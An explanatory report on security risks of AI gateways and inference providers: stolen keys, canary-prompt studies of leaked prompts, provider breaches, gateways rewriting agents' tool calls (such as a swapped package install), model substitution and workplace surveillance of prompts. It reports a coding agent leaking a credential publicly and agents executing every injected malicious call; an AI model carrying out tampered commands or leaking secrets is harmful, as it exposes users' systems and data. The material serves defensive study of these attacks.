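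Cancelling a stolen key is also harder when everyone depends on it. Cancelling Osei's key interrupts one person's work, but cancelling the gateway's key stops every program that uses that provider until an administrator installs a new one. The company may therefore wait to confirm the theft before it cancels the gateway's key, which gives the thief more time.

Keeping keys on a gateway still helps in an attack like the one in March, because malware on a programmer's laptop would find only a credential for the gateway. The thief could try to send requests with it, but a gateway that accepts connections only from the company's network would refuse them. Gateways open to the internet lack this protection, and strangers found and used the decoy gateways that Liu and colleagues set up.

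### When the gateway itself writes keys into its logs

A flaw in the gateway software can also expose keys, without any malware. LiteLLM disclosed one such flaw on 18 March 2026, six days before TeamPCP uploaded its malicious update.

The fault was in how LiteLLM handled guardrails, which are checks that screen prompts or answers for problems. If an operator's custom check returned the complete request as part of its result, LiteLLM logged that result, which could include the request's API key in plain text. Administrators who could view the spending logs could read the key. If the company sent its gateway's records to a separate monitoring service, anyone with access to that service could read it too.

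LiteLLM rated the fault as high severity and fixed it, but listed its duration as unknown. It reported that people could have seen the keys, but did not report any actual theft. Every user's credential passes through the gateway, so one logging mistake can put a whole company's credentials in the logs. In this case the leak came from a screening feature, and only companies that had added custom checks could have been affected.

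The people who could read those logs may have needed to see spending figures but not other people's keys. An attacker who stole one of their logins could have obtained keys that gave far more access than the login itself. The same thing happened at Okta, where access to a support system gave the attacker working logins to customers' accounts.

### Whether to install updates straight away

After March, PyPI recommended that programmers set their tools to ignore any package less than a few days old. A three-day wait would have kept out all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, because PyPI blocked each within three hours. Operators who use Docker images would need a similar delay for those, since the setting applies only to Python packages.

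Delaying an update leaves operators exposed when the new version fixes a security flaw. An operator whose gateway was writing keys into its logs needed the fix immediately, and some of F5's customers were in danger because they had put off an update that looked minor. PyPI therefore advises combining the delay with a scanner that identifies urgent security fixes, so that operators can install those at once. The scanner is another program with access to the company's systems, as Trivy was at LiteLLM.

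A delay also works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime. The discovery in March was partly luck, since McMahon was using the package and a bug in the malware made it hard to miss. Well-written malware might go undetected for longer than three days, as the SolarWinds backdoor did for about nine months.

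## How prompts leak from gateways and the companies behind them

The thieves who attacked LiteLLM in October wanted provider keys, which a company can cancel once it learns of the theft. A company can't recall a leaked prompt, though. If a stranger reads R. Osei's question about the failed invoice export, the company can change the database password sent with it, but it can't take back the source code. Copies of prompts also end up in many places, some of which belong to companies the customer has never heard of.

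### Where the text stays after the answer arrives

Suppose Osei's request goes through a hosted gateway to an aggregator, and from there to an inference provider. The answer comes back in seconds, but any of the three could still have the question and the password afterwards.

| Place | Why a copy is there | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| The coding assistant's history on the laptop | So that Osei can resume the session | Until someone deletes it |
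| Gateway log | To investigate incidents | As long as the operator chooses |
| Cache | To avoid repeating work when a similar request arrives | Usually minutes or hours |
| Error trace | To let engineers reproduce a fault | As long as the error-monitoring service keeps it |
| Retry queue | To send the request again if the provider fails | Usually seconds, longer during an outage |
| Abuse-monitoring store | To let the provider's staff investigate misuse | Often weeks |
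| Test samples | To try new software on realistic requests | Until someone remembers to delete them |
| The next company's systems | It runs the model or passes the request on | As long as that company chooses |

Even with prompt logging switched off, prompts may be saved in error traces, which operators can easily overlook because a separate program often collects them. If a request crashes the gateway, that program may save the whole request and send it to an outside monitoring company. A retry queue also has to hold the full text of a request so that the gateway can resend it. A cache of answers may keep only a short code computed from each question, but it has to keep the answers themselves.

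The gateway has no control over the history on the laptop. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* describes the prompt logs that Claude Code, Cursor and similar programs leave on the computers where people run them. Talos collected enough of these logs from malicious users to study how those users work with AI. A thief who gets into Osei's laptop could read the same kind of file.

A court can order a provider to keep text that it would prefer to delete. Customers also have little control over the other companies that handle their prompts. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a breach at Fireworks AI, an inference provider, exposed customer data and some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a notes and documents app. It was the second security incident Fireworks had disclosed. Notion AI users may not have known that Fireworks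 would receive their questions.

### DeepSeek's open log database

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz checked the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including the text of users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could also have changed or deleted the data. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, but the public doesn't know whether anyone else found it first.

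As at Okta, the secrets were in records that staff kept for ordinary technical work. An AI gateway produces similar records, so its operator could make the same mistake.

### How Dragos tracked its prompts

Wiz could see DeepSeek's database from outside, but most copying of prompts leaves no sign a customer would notice. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, led a study that detected some of this copying. His team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained canary credentials, which are planted secrets with no legitimate use (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

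KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the method, which worked roughly like this:

1. The team created a secret, such as a web link, a machine name or a key to an Amazon cloud account. The keys were genuine, but the accounts behind them were empty and logged everything that happened in them.
2. It put the secret in a single prompt and recorded the model, the gateway and the privacy setting for that prompt.
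3. It sent the prompt and waited for someone to use the secret.
4. When someone did, the team looked up the secret and found the exact prompt it had come from.

Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it meant that a person or program had read that prompt. But a prompt may pass through several companies, so the team also wanted to know which ones had handled it. Moore called his solution "something like traceroute for AI inference", after a tool that lists the machines between a computer and a website.

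Some of the team's prompts contained the address of an image on Dragos's servers, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address and the time of the request. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. An intermediary that receives an error from the next company often wraps it in its own error message, so the final message can show the whole chain of companies.

Dragos traced about two thousand routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. The number of hidden companies may be smaller, since one system can appear on many routes and an unidentified machine may be an ordinary server that a provider rents. But customers who choose a provider for its privacy policy can't check the policy of a company they don't know is involved. Khandelwal (2026) reports in *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* that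 one seller also added about a thousand hidden tokens to every prompt.

### Theft inside three inference providers

The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from inside three inference providers. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. None of the companies knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

In the largest theft, the team sent a couple of hundred Amazon keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, with each key in only one request. The attacker got every request from those periods. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, not taking them from the machines that ran the models or from an archive of finished conversations. The provider has not confirmed this, but unless it was also storing rejected requests, it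 is hard to see how else the attacker could have got them.

The attacker tested some of the keys within hours. Khandelwal reports that the attacker then listed the accounts' stored files, searched Amazon's services for holding passwords and settings, and tried to create new users to keep access if the owners cancelled the keys. Like the October LiteLLM thieves, the attacker was interested in AI models, and tried to reach them through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them.

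The same attacker seems to have broken into two of the three providers, because someone used secrets from both together from a single rented server. On 1 November this attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to check whether stolen keys still worked.

The providers were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos considered it almost certain that the attackers had copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Dragos had to infer this because it could watch only its own secrets. The inference is strong for the late October theft, because the attacker took every decoy sent in those periods and had no obvious way to tell decoys from other requests as they arrived.

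### Sellers who switched on logging

Some sellers on an online marketplace for access to models read prompts without breaking into anything. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Dragos*, the marketplace gives each request to the cheapest seller. These sellers listed models at very low prices, turned on ordinary request logging and waited for prompts to arrive.

Several of these readers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in as administrator to the servers the prompts mentioned. The same computer tested several of the planted Amazon keys.

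Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different gateway, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. A customer who deliberately avoided the marketplace could still have had a prompt read by a stranger in France. The gateway's operator later told Dragos that it had stopped forwarding traffic there.

Cornelißen also reports Dragos's finding that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A thief who sells access through a stolen key could therefore profit from both the sale and any passwords in the buyers' prompts.

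### The laboratory that opened the links

Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers after a request has been served. The privacy settings therefore failed to keep the links from the systems that opened them. The higher share doesn't show that the settings attracted attention, because marked and unmarked prompts may have taken different routes.

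Some American hosting providers resell the laboratory's models, and prompts sent to them set off visits from the same system. A customer who chose an American host to keep text away from the laboratory may therefore have sent it there anyway.

Dragos's post did not name the laboratory. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos had identified the laboratory as MiniMax. Atlas Cloud, a hosting company, told customers to treat any sensitive information they had sent to MiniMax as exposed. OpenRouter emailed its users a similar warning about MiniMax models and advised them to replace their keys. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the researcher sent the prompts.

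That delay matters because a model with web access may open a link to answer a question, but it would do so within seconds or minutes. If something opens the link two to five days later, somebody must have stored the link, though not necessarily the rest of the prompt.

A security monitor that collects links from a company's traffic and opens them to check for malware or abuse could explain many of these visits without anybody reading the prompts. Even so, it would have taken material from requests that customers had asked the company not to keep. It also wouldn't easily explain why, as Khandelwal reports, someone used a program on another company's cloud to try to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, or why this happened only with the laboratory's models.

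In the other incident, someone posted the secret link from one of Dragos's prompts in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so whoever posted the link must have got the rest from a stored copy. These people may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint. That would be a legitimate reason to look up the link, but they could do so only because the company had kept it for more than three weeks.

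Dragos also found that a large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request. This is weaker evidence because the request went to the provider's search service, which is supposed to visit web pages. The provider may have added the link to a list of pages to revisit without keeping the prompt.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published three days after Dragos's post, states that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company removed three providers and notified all customers it thought might be affected. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model). Some of these withdrawals were only precautionary, so not all of the endpoints necessarily leaked.

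The pattern of the thefts supports OpenRouter's claim that the fault lay elsewhere, though the company has an interest in making that claim. An attacker inside an aggregator could have read prompts bound for many different providers, but Dragos found the break-ins at three specific providers. A large, continuing theft at OpenRouter is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the providers involved or said whether the three that OpenRouter removed are the three where Dragos found attackers. Based on a social media post, Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the removed companies were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. If that is right, OpenRouter did not remove Together AI, which has confirmed that an intruder took customers' prompts. Customers therefore can't assume that every provider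 OpenRouter kept was unaffected.

Three providers published notices, and each describes a different kind of failure.

**Together AI**'s *Security event* describes a leak of customers' prompts from June and July 2026, mainly from four days between 24 June and 14 July. The company had collected samples of the prompts to test its software and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code on GitHub. An intruder used the credential to download the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoy credentials. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

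Phala, which specialises in enclave-based services meant to prevent the operator from reading prompts, lost control of a working server. Cornelißen reports that the server was handling customers' requests without all of its intended protections, and that an attacker who took it over could read requests as they were processed. The notice covers requests for one DeepSeek model that arrived through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November, a little over 18 days.

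A routing error at **Novita** sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service. Novita warned that third parties might have read or stored them, but gave no dates. Prompts sent to another host could have reached the laboratory through an error like this, although Dragos's findings also covered hosts that deliberately resold its models.

NEAR AI, a provider that is not on OpenRouter's list, reported a break-in similar to Phala's. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a free program that many companies use to run models. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests on one server, including some in the company's confidential mode. The intruder also retrieved chat histories and logs from 18 older AI agents, and two customers' API keys were exposed in logs.

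These notices are useful evidence because they don't depend entirely on Dragos's interpretation. Together found the decoys among its own stolen samples, and Phala found a compromised server. OpenRouter says some affected providers have not published anything, so customers can't assume that a silent provider is safe.

### What a zero-retention promise can and cannot do

A provider has to read a prompt before it can answer it. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider promises to delete the text after answering or never write it to storage. An attacker who copies each request as it arrives still has the text, whatever the provider does with its own copy.

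Moore said, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." In two of the three break-ins, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR. The theft of those requests alone doesn't prove that the provider broke its promise, since an attacker could have read them while the provider was processing them.

The promise also binds only the company that made it. Suppose Osei's employer selects ZDR in its account with an aggregator, and the aggregator stores no text and sends the request only to a provider that has promised the same. If that provider quietly buys capacity from a marketplace seller, the seller may not have made that promise. Osei's employer has no contract with the seller and probably doesn't know its name. Even if every company in the chain had made the promise, the employer would still have to trust each of them to keep it.

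An aggregator's ZDR label therefore depends heavily on what the aggregator knows about its providers. OpenRouter now plans to run tests like Dragos's regularly, check whether providers forward requests to others, and require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores the label to any endpoint. These plans suggest that the label was previously based more on providers' stated policies than on tests of their behavior.

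The incidents show where a promise would have helped:

| Incident | What the outsider could read | Would a ZDR promise have helped, if the provider had kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Stored test samples | Yes, provided it covered the samples |
| Largest theft that Dragos found | Requests as they arrived | No |
| Phala | Requests during processing | No, but it could have kept earlier requests out of reach |
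| Marketplace sellers | Requests in the sellers' own logs | Only if the seller had made the promise too |
| Novita | Requests sent on to MiniMax | Only if MiniMax had made the promise too |

ZDR is still worth having, because a provider that really deletes prompts has no archive to steal. DeepSeek's open database would have exposed far less if the company had not been logging chats. But ZDR doesn't guarantee that nobody will see the text, so it is a mistake to rely on it when sending passwords or customer records.

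### What the study cannot measure

The two million test prompts don't give a leak rate for AI traffic as a whole, because Dragos chose where to send them. The Chinese laboratory's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts its models received. If half of all the test prompts had gone to those models, over 25% of the total would have led to a visit. If only 1% had gone there, the figure would have been over 0.5%. Neither figure would describe an ordinary company's traffic, which might include no requests to that laboratory.

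The results also mix very different events. A criminal testing a stolen Amazon key, a stranger typing in a password and a program visiting a web link all mean that something read the prompt, but they don't imply the same harm to a customer. A combined count would therefore be hard to interpret.

Providers where nobody used a canary are not necessarily safe. If Dragos had sent a provider 1,000 prompts at random times and seen no secret used, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such prompts led to a use it could detect. But a thief could copy prompts without trying the keys, perhaps because they wanted source code or recognised the decoys. A company could also store every prompt or train a model on it without opening any links. The tests also could not detect an attacker who broke in after they ended.

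Delays add to the uncertainty. People posted one link on Feishu 24 days after the prompt was sent, and a thief could hold a stolen key for longer than that before trying it. People may have copied some of the November prompts but not yet used them when Dragos published its findings.

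## How an intermediary can change answers and tool calls

Most of the people Dragos caught had only read or copied prompts. But an AI gateway decrypts each answer and encrypts it again before passing it on, so whoever controls the gateway can also change the answer.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that users who choose a gateway agree to let it read their traffic but never agree to let it alter commands. A coding assistant can't enforce that distinction because it accepts any tool call in the correct format. This is reasonable on a direct connection to the provider, where no intermediary could have replaced the call, but the assistant does the same when the connection runs through a gateway.

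### A changed install command

In the invoice example, the model tells R. Osei's assistant to install a package called `csv-tools`. Suppose someone who controls the gateway changes one letter in the package's name.

| | Tool call |
|---|---|
| What the model wrote | `run_command: pip install csv-tools` |
| What the assistant received | `run_command: pip install csv-toolz` |

Suppose also that the invented package `csv-toolz` only displays a greeting, though a criminal would choose one that steals passwords. The altered command has the right format, and the certificate belongs to the gateway that Osei's company chose. The assistant has no original command to compare it with, so it installs the wrong package. Osei might spot the misspelling if the assistant asked for approval, but many programmers let their assistants run commands without asking.

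### Why the assistant cannot check the source

A digital signature would expose a gateway's change to a tool call. The provider would sign each tool call with a private key, and the assistant would check the signature with the matching public key. The gateway could still read the call, but it couldn't produce a valid signature for a different one.

Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs its tool calls, according to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026). They also tested four coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and none checked whether an answer had changed on the way.

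Anthropic's answers contain a field called "signature", but it comes with the model's thinking blocks, which are records of its reasoning. A sample answer in Anthropic's documentation has no signature on the answer text itself. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the field lets the provider confirm, when the customer sends a thinking block back, that it came from Claude. On its newest models, Anthropic also checks that the earlier conversation comes back unchanged. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this is to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. The provider makes these checks when the next request arrives, and by then Osei's assistant may already have installed the wrong package.

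Phala, one of the smaller providers in the Dragos case, issues signed receipts for its answers. But Phala's *verify signature* warns that ordinary client programs don't check the receipts, so the customer needs special software.

Luo and colleagues designed a signing system that would work through a gateway. A program at the provider signs each answer, and a small program on the programmer's computer checks the signature before the assistant acts. They had to solve two practical problems:

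- Honest gateways often reformat answers, for example by reordering fields or joining pieces together, and this would break a signature on the exact text. The system therefore signs only what determines the assistant's actions, such as the name, arguments and order of the tool calls.
- A dishonest gateway could delete the signature and pretend that the provider never signs. The checking program therefore knows in advance which providers sign and rejects any unsigned answer from them.

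In tests on new-api, a popular open-source gateway, the system rejected every altered answer, accepted every unaltered one, and added 0.0167% to the waiting time. That delay is too small to explain why providers haven't adopted signing. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a workable defence must suit the incentives of users, gateways and providers. Providers may see little reason to help the customers of resellers who break the providers' terms, though signing would also benefit companies with legitimate gateways. Signatures also wouldn't protect the password in Osei's request, because the gateway reads the request before the provider can sign anything.

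### Tampering and theft at 428 services

Liu and colleagues tested the 28 paid and 400 free services they had collected for tampering. They opened an account with each one and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command could do no damage. The agent carried out every tool call it received while the team watched for suspicious activity. They also sent canary credentials for Amazon's cloud and the key to a small cryptocurrency wallet, then waited to see whether anyone used them.

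| What happened | Paid services (28) | Free services (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The service put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Someone used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone took the planted cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 |

The team counted a service as malicious only if it replaced a tool call with an attacker's command or package, so the first row excludes harmless reformatting. Some of the services hid their behavior from simple tests, so the true number may be higher. The cryptocurrency was worth less than $50.

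The zeros for paid services are weak evidence that paying makes a customer safer. If credentials leaked from about 4% of paid services, as they did from free ones, a sample of 28 would still show no cases about 30% of the time.

The thief may also be a company the customer never deals with. Crosley describes a chain in which a Taobao reseller buys from another reseller, who buys from an aggregator, which sends the request to the company running the model. Any of them could copy the credential. If several services bought from the same dishonest supplier, the 17 cases could involve fewer than 17 thieves. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that one compromised service can also change a tool call without the others detecting it.

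### The leaked key and the decoy gateways

Liu and colleagues ran two more experiments to see how other people's traffic ends up in such chains. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups. Strangers used it to generate 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens, and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a reseller or someone else had reused the key.

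In the second, they set up poorly secured gateways at 20 domain names and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and people later built them into working routes to AI models. Traffic then arrived from users who had probably never heard of the decoys. It totalled about 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions.

Anyone controlling the decoys could have altered commands in all 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so even a crude change would probably have worked. Even when a gateway's operator is honest, an attacker can gain the same power by taking over a badly secured gateway or by planting malicious code in the gateway software, as the LiteLLM attackers did.

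### What coding assistants do with an altered answer

Liu and colleagues measured how services behave, but a malicious tool call does harm only if the assistant carries it out. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether coding assistants do so. They gave real bug-fixing tasks to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, and connected them to a gateway of their own. The gateway replayed answers the team had recorded earlier and inserted one malicious tool call in each run, so any difference from an ordinary run came from the inserted call rather than from variation in the model's answers.

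The team wrote 400 malicious calls, 100 each for running harmful code, writing faulty code, stealing private data and installing harmful packages. They tried each call on three tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per set-up. None of the four assistants blocked any of the calls, however crudely or subtly the gateway had changed the answer.

Stricter built-in settings did not help. In planning mode, Claude Code is supposed to read files without changing them, but this restriction was an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on tool calls the model hadn't written. Some assistants can ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same malicious gateway.

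Fu and colleagues didn't test the setting in which a person approves each action, so their result doesn't show how many of the malicious calls a careful programmer would have caught. They also tried each combination of task and malicious call only once.

A programmer might not notice the tampering. When Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code with four different models, its success at the original tasks fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Luo and colleagues found that software tests are also poor at detecting tampering. In 60 runs on bugs from Django, a popular framework for building websites, their altered answers introduced security flaws. The finished code failed a hidden security check in 69% of the altered runs and 10.5% of the unaltered ones. But it passed the ordinary tests at similar rates, in 52% of altered runs and 58% of unaltered ones.

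### Checks on the programmer's computer

Without a signature, software on the programmer's computer can only judge whether a command looks dangerous. Liu and colleagues tested three measures of this kind:

- an allowlist, which blocks downloads from unapproved websites and the installation of unapproved packages
- a screening program that flags unusual tool calls
- a log of requests and answers, which cannot stop an attack but can help to establish afterwards what it exposed

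Fu and colleagues also tried an allowlist and a second model that reviewed each tool call over a direct connection to its provider, bypassing the gateway.

| Check | Study | Malicious calls caught | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Liu and colleagues | 100%, but 0% when the attacker planned for it | Blocked 1.0% of harmless commands |
| Screening | Liu and colleagues | 89% of plain changes, about half of subtler ones | Flagged 6.7% of harmless commands |
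| Allowlist | Fu and colleagues | 31% to 44% | 30% to 44% of the calls it blocked were harmless |
| Review by a second model | Fu and colleagues | 39% to 64% | 9% to 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless |

The two allowlist results differ so much mainly because the studies tested different attacks. Liu and colleagues used commands that downloaded something or installed a package, the kinds of command an allowlist checks. Many of the calls in Fu and colleagues' set did neither. Almost a third of them created or edited a file, and a faulty line of code has no website or package name to check.

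An allowlist is still worth using. It would stop `csv-toolz` if it covered package names as well as websites. At a 1% error rate, it would wrongly block about ten commands in every thousand, while screening at 6.7% would raise 67 false alarms, which programmers would probably start to ignore. Neither check can verify that the model wrote the command. Requiring a person to approve risky commands adds some protection, at least against changes that a person would recognise.

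### Substituted models

A reseller could also cheat without altering any commands, by charging for an expensive model, running a cheaper one and keeping the difference. The customer would see a normal answer labeled with the expected model's name. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) notes that a gateway chooses which model receives each request and supplies the usage record that determines the charge.

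In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial sellers of model access whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 academic papers. They examined three popular ones closely, using a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions. Of the 24 model offerings they tested, 11 failed the identity check and three more differed substantially from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the three sellers. A scientist who used one of these sellers could have published results about the wrong model.

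Fingerprinting can be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the sellers' intentions. They also left out services that document where requests go, such as OpenRouter, so the failure rate doesn't apply to those services.

Wu and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. They asked 20 services factual and reasoning questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 could usually answer but cheaper models often couldn't. In the first round, seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results from the official model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst service got 41% of the Opus questions right, while the official model got them all.

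A low score does not prove substitution, because added instructions or a stricter refusal policy can also produce wrong answers. A normal score doesn't rule it out either, because a reseller that substituted a similar model for some of its traffic would probably have passed. In a simulation that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, the test detected the difference only 4% of the time.

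### Inflated bills

Wu and colleagues also sent identical requests to the services and to the official providers, and compared the input token counts they reported. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official provider did. For one Astra question, the official provider reported 36 tokens, while three of the five services reported more than 4,400.

A service might have added its own long system prompt to each request, in which case the model did process the extra tokens. One of the five presented itself as a coding assistant, which normally comes with long instructions. A service could also have reported a false token count. Customers can't tell which happened, because the service controls the usage record.

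Six of the 20 services let customers check their account balance automatically, and all six charged exactly what their reported usage implied. Only one of the six was among the five services with large surpluses, so it is the only one known to have billed for the extra tokens. At its prices, the surplus on the short Astra question cost less than a tenth of a cent, because most of the extra tokens qualified for a cheaper rate. A million such requests would cost nearly $900 extra. Customers can detect the surplus only by comparing the token count with the official one, because the price per token is correct.

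### Why one study found tampering and another did not

Wu and colleagues also asked the services for code and installation instructions, and confirmed no malicious additions in the 3,332 answers they examined. Automatic checks flagged 91 answers, but the team read them and judged them all harmless.

Four services returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the requests had forbidden them. One service returned 24 of these, and none appeared when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and the team didn't run them. The service may have added the calls, or the model may have ignored the instruction. Either way, an assistant should check for itself that a tool is allowed before running a call.

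Wu and colleagues found no malicious code, while Liu and colleagues found nine malicious services, but these results are compatible because the teams tested different markets in different ways. Liu and colleagues collected most of their services from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and nearly all were free. Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal. They also sent single requests and ran none of the returned commands, while Liu and colleagues ran full agent sessions with credentials worth stealing. Wu and colleagues would have missed a service that tampers only with sessions like those.

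The chance of finding a malicious service depends more on the number of services tested than on the number of answers collected. About 2% of the services in Liu and colleagues' sample injected code. If the same share of English-language services did so, a sample of 20 would contain no malicious service about 65% of the time. In that case, collecting thousands more answers from the same 20 services would not reveal one.

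None of these studies measured how often reputable enterprise gateways tamper with traffic. Liu and colleagues did not cover enterprise or invitation-only services, and Wu and colleagues excluded any that required a company to register. Fu and colleagues measured the effects of tampering by a malicious gateway they built themselves. Enterprise vendors have contracts and reputations to lose, so they probably tamper with answers far less often than anonymous resellers do, but their customers can't confirm this from the answers they receive. If tests of 300 randomly chosen enterprise gateways found no tampering, they would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% of enterprise gateways tamper in ways the tests could detect.

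## Who can use a gateway to watch people

The resellers that altered commands or swapped models were deceiving their customers. An employer, a court or a government can often read the text in a gateway legally, without deceiving anyone or breaking in. Strong passwords and encryption do little to prevent this, because these parties either have an administrator's login or can order someone who does to hand over the records.

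### What prompts tell an employer

Many employers already log the websites their staff visit. They would learn much more from an archive of prompts, as these invented entries for R. Osei show.

| Subject | In a log of websites | In an archive of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Health | A visit to a hospital's website | "I start chemotherapy in March. How do I ask for Fridays off without saying why?" |
| Job-hunting | A visit to a recruitment site | "Rewrite my CV for this job", with a competitor's advertisement attached |
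| Complaints | A visit to a government page on employment rights | A draft grievance that names a manager and three witnesses |
| Union activity | A visit to a union's website | "Write a message asking the night shift to join" |

The website log shows that Osei looked up the hospital but not why, and Osei might have been planning to visit a relative. The prompt usually includes the reason, and a draft letter shows what Osei plans to do next.

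Someone with access to the archive can search every employee's prompts for the word "union" in seconds. They could also have a model read all the prompts and list the people most likely to resign. Reading the private text of a thousand employees used to take too many hours to be worthwhile, but a model can do it cheaply.

Such a list would contain mistakes. A personnel manager asks about redundancy law as part of the job, and a parent asking about a child's addiction may sound as if they are describing their own. The archive also holds information about people who never used the AI, because assistants send whole files to the model, and a file might contain a colleague's sick notes.

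Administrators can abuse this access for private reasons too. In 2013, the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. In several of these cases, they had looked up partners or former partners. Few companies supervise their administrators as closely as the NSA is supposed to supervise its analysts.

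### What European law allows

In the leading European case, Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Romania, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer clients' questions. In July 2007 the company told him it had monitored the account and accused him of using the internet for personal reasons. When he denied it, the company produced a 45-page transcript of eight days of messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate, and later dismissed him.

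The Romanian courts upheld Bărbulescu's dismissal. In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by eleven votes to six that those courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. The court's *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017) explains that the company had banned personal use and that Bărbulescu knew about the ban. But nobody had told him beforehand that the company might read his messages. The judges also held that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to zero.

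The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) sets out what national courts must now ask about such monitoring:

- Did the employer clearly tell the worker in advance that it might monitor, and how?
- How much did it monitor, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
- Did it have a legitimate reason? Reading the content of messages needs a weightier one than recording when and to whom someone sent them.
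- Could it have achieved its aim without reading the full content?
- What happened to the worker as a result, and did the employer use the results only for its stated aim?
- Did the worker have safeguards, particularly against the employer reading messages without prior notice?

A company that archives every prompt to control its AI bill would struggle with the fourth question, because it needs only metadata to track spending. A company that searches prompts for leaked customer records has a better answer, because it has to read the text to find them, but it would still have to explain why it keeps the prompts in which the search finds nothing. If a manager then uses the archive to see who is looking for another job, the company is no longer using the results of its monitoring for its stated aim.

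The judgment doesn't forbid monitoring, and employers have won several later cases. The European Court of Human Rights' *Surveillance at workplace* (2022) summarises one in which a Spanish supermarket secretly filmed staff it suspected of theft. The judges accepted the lack of notice because the supermarket had reasonable grounds for suspicion and had lost a lot of stock. In another, the French national railway opened files on an employee's work computer that he had not properly marked as private. These cases support investigating a particular suspicion more clearly than recording everyone all the time.

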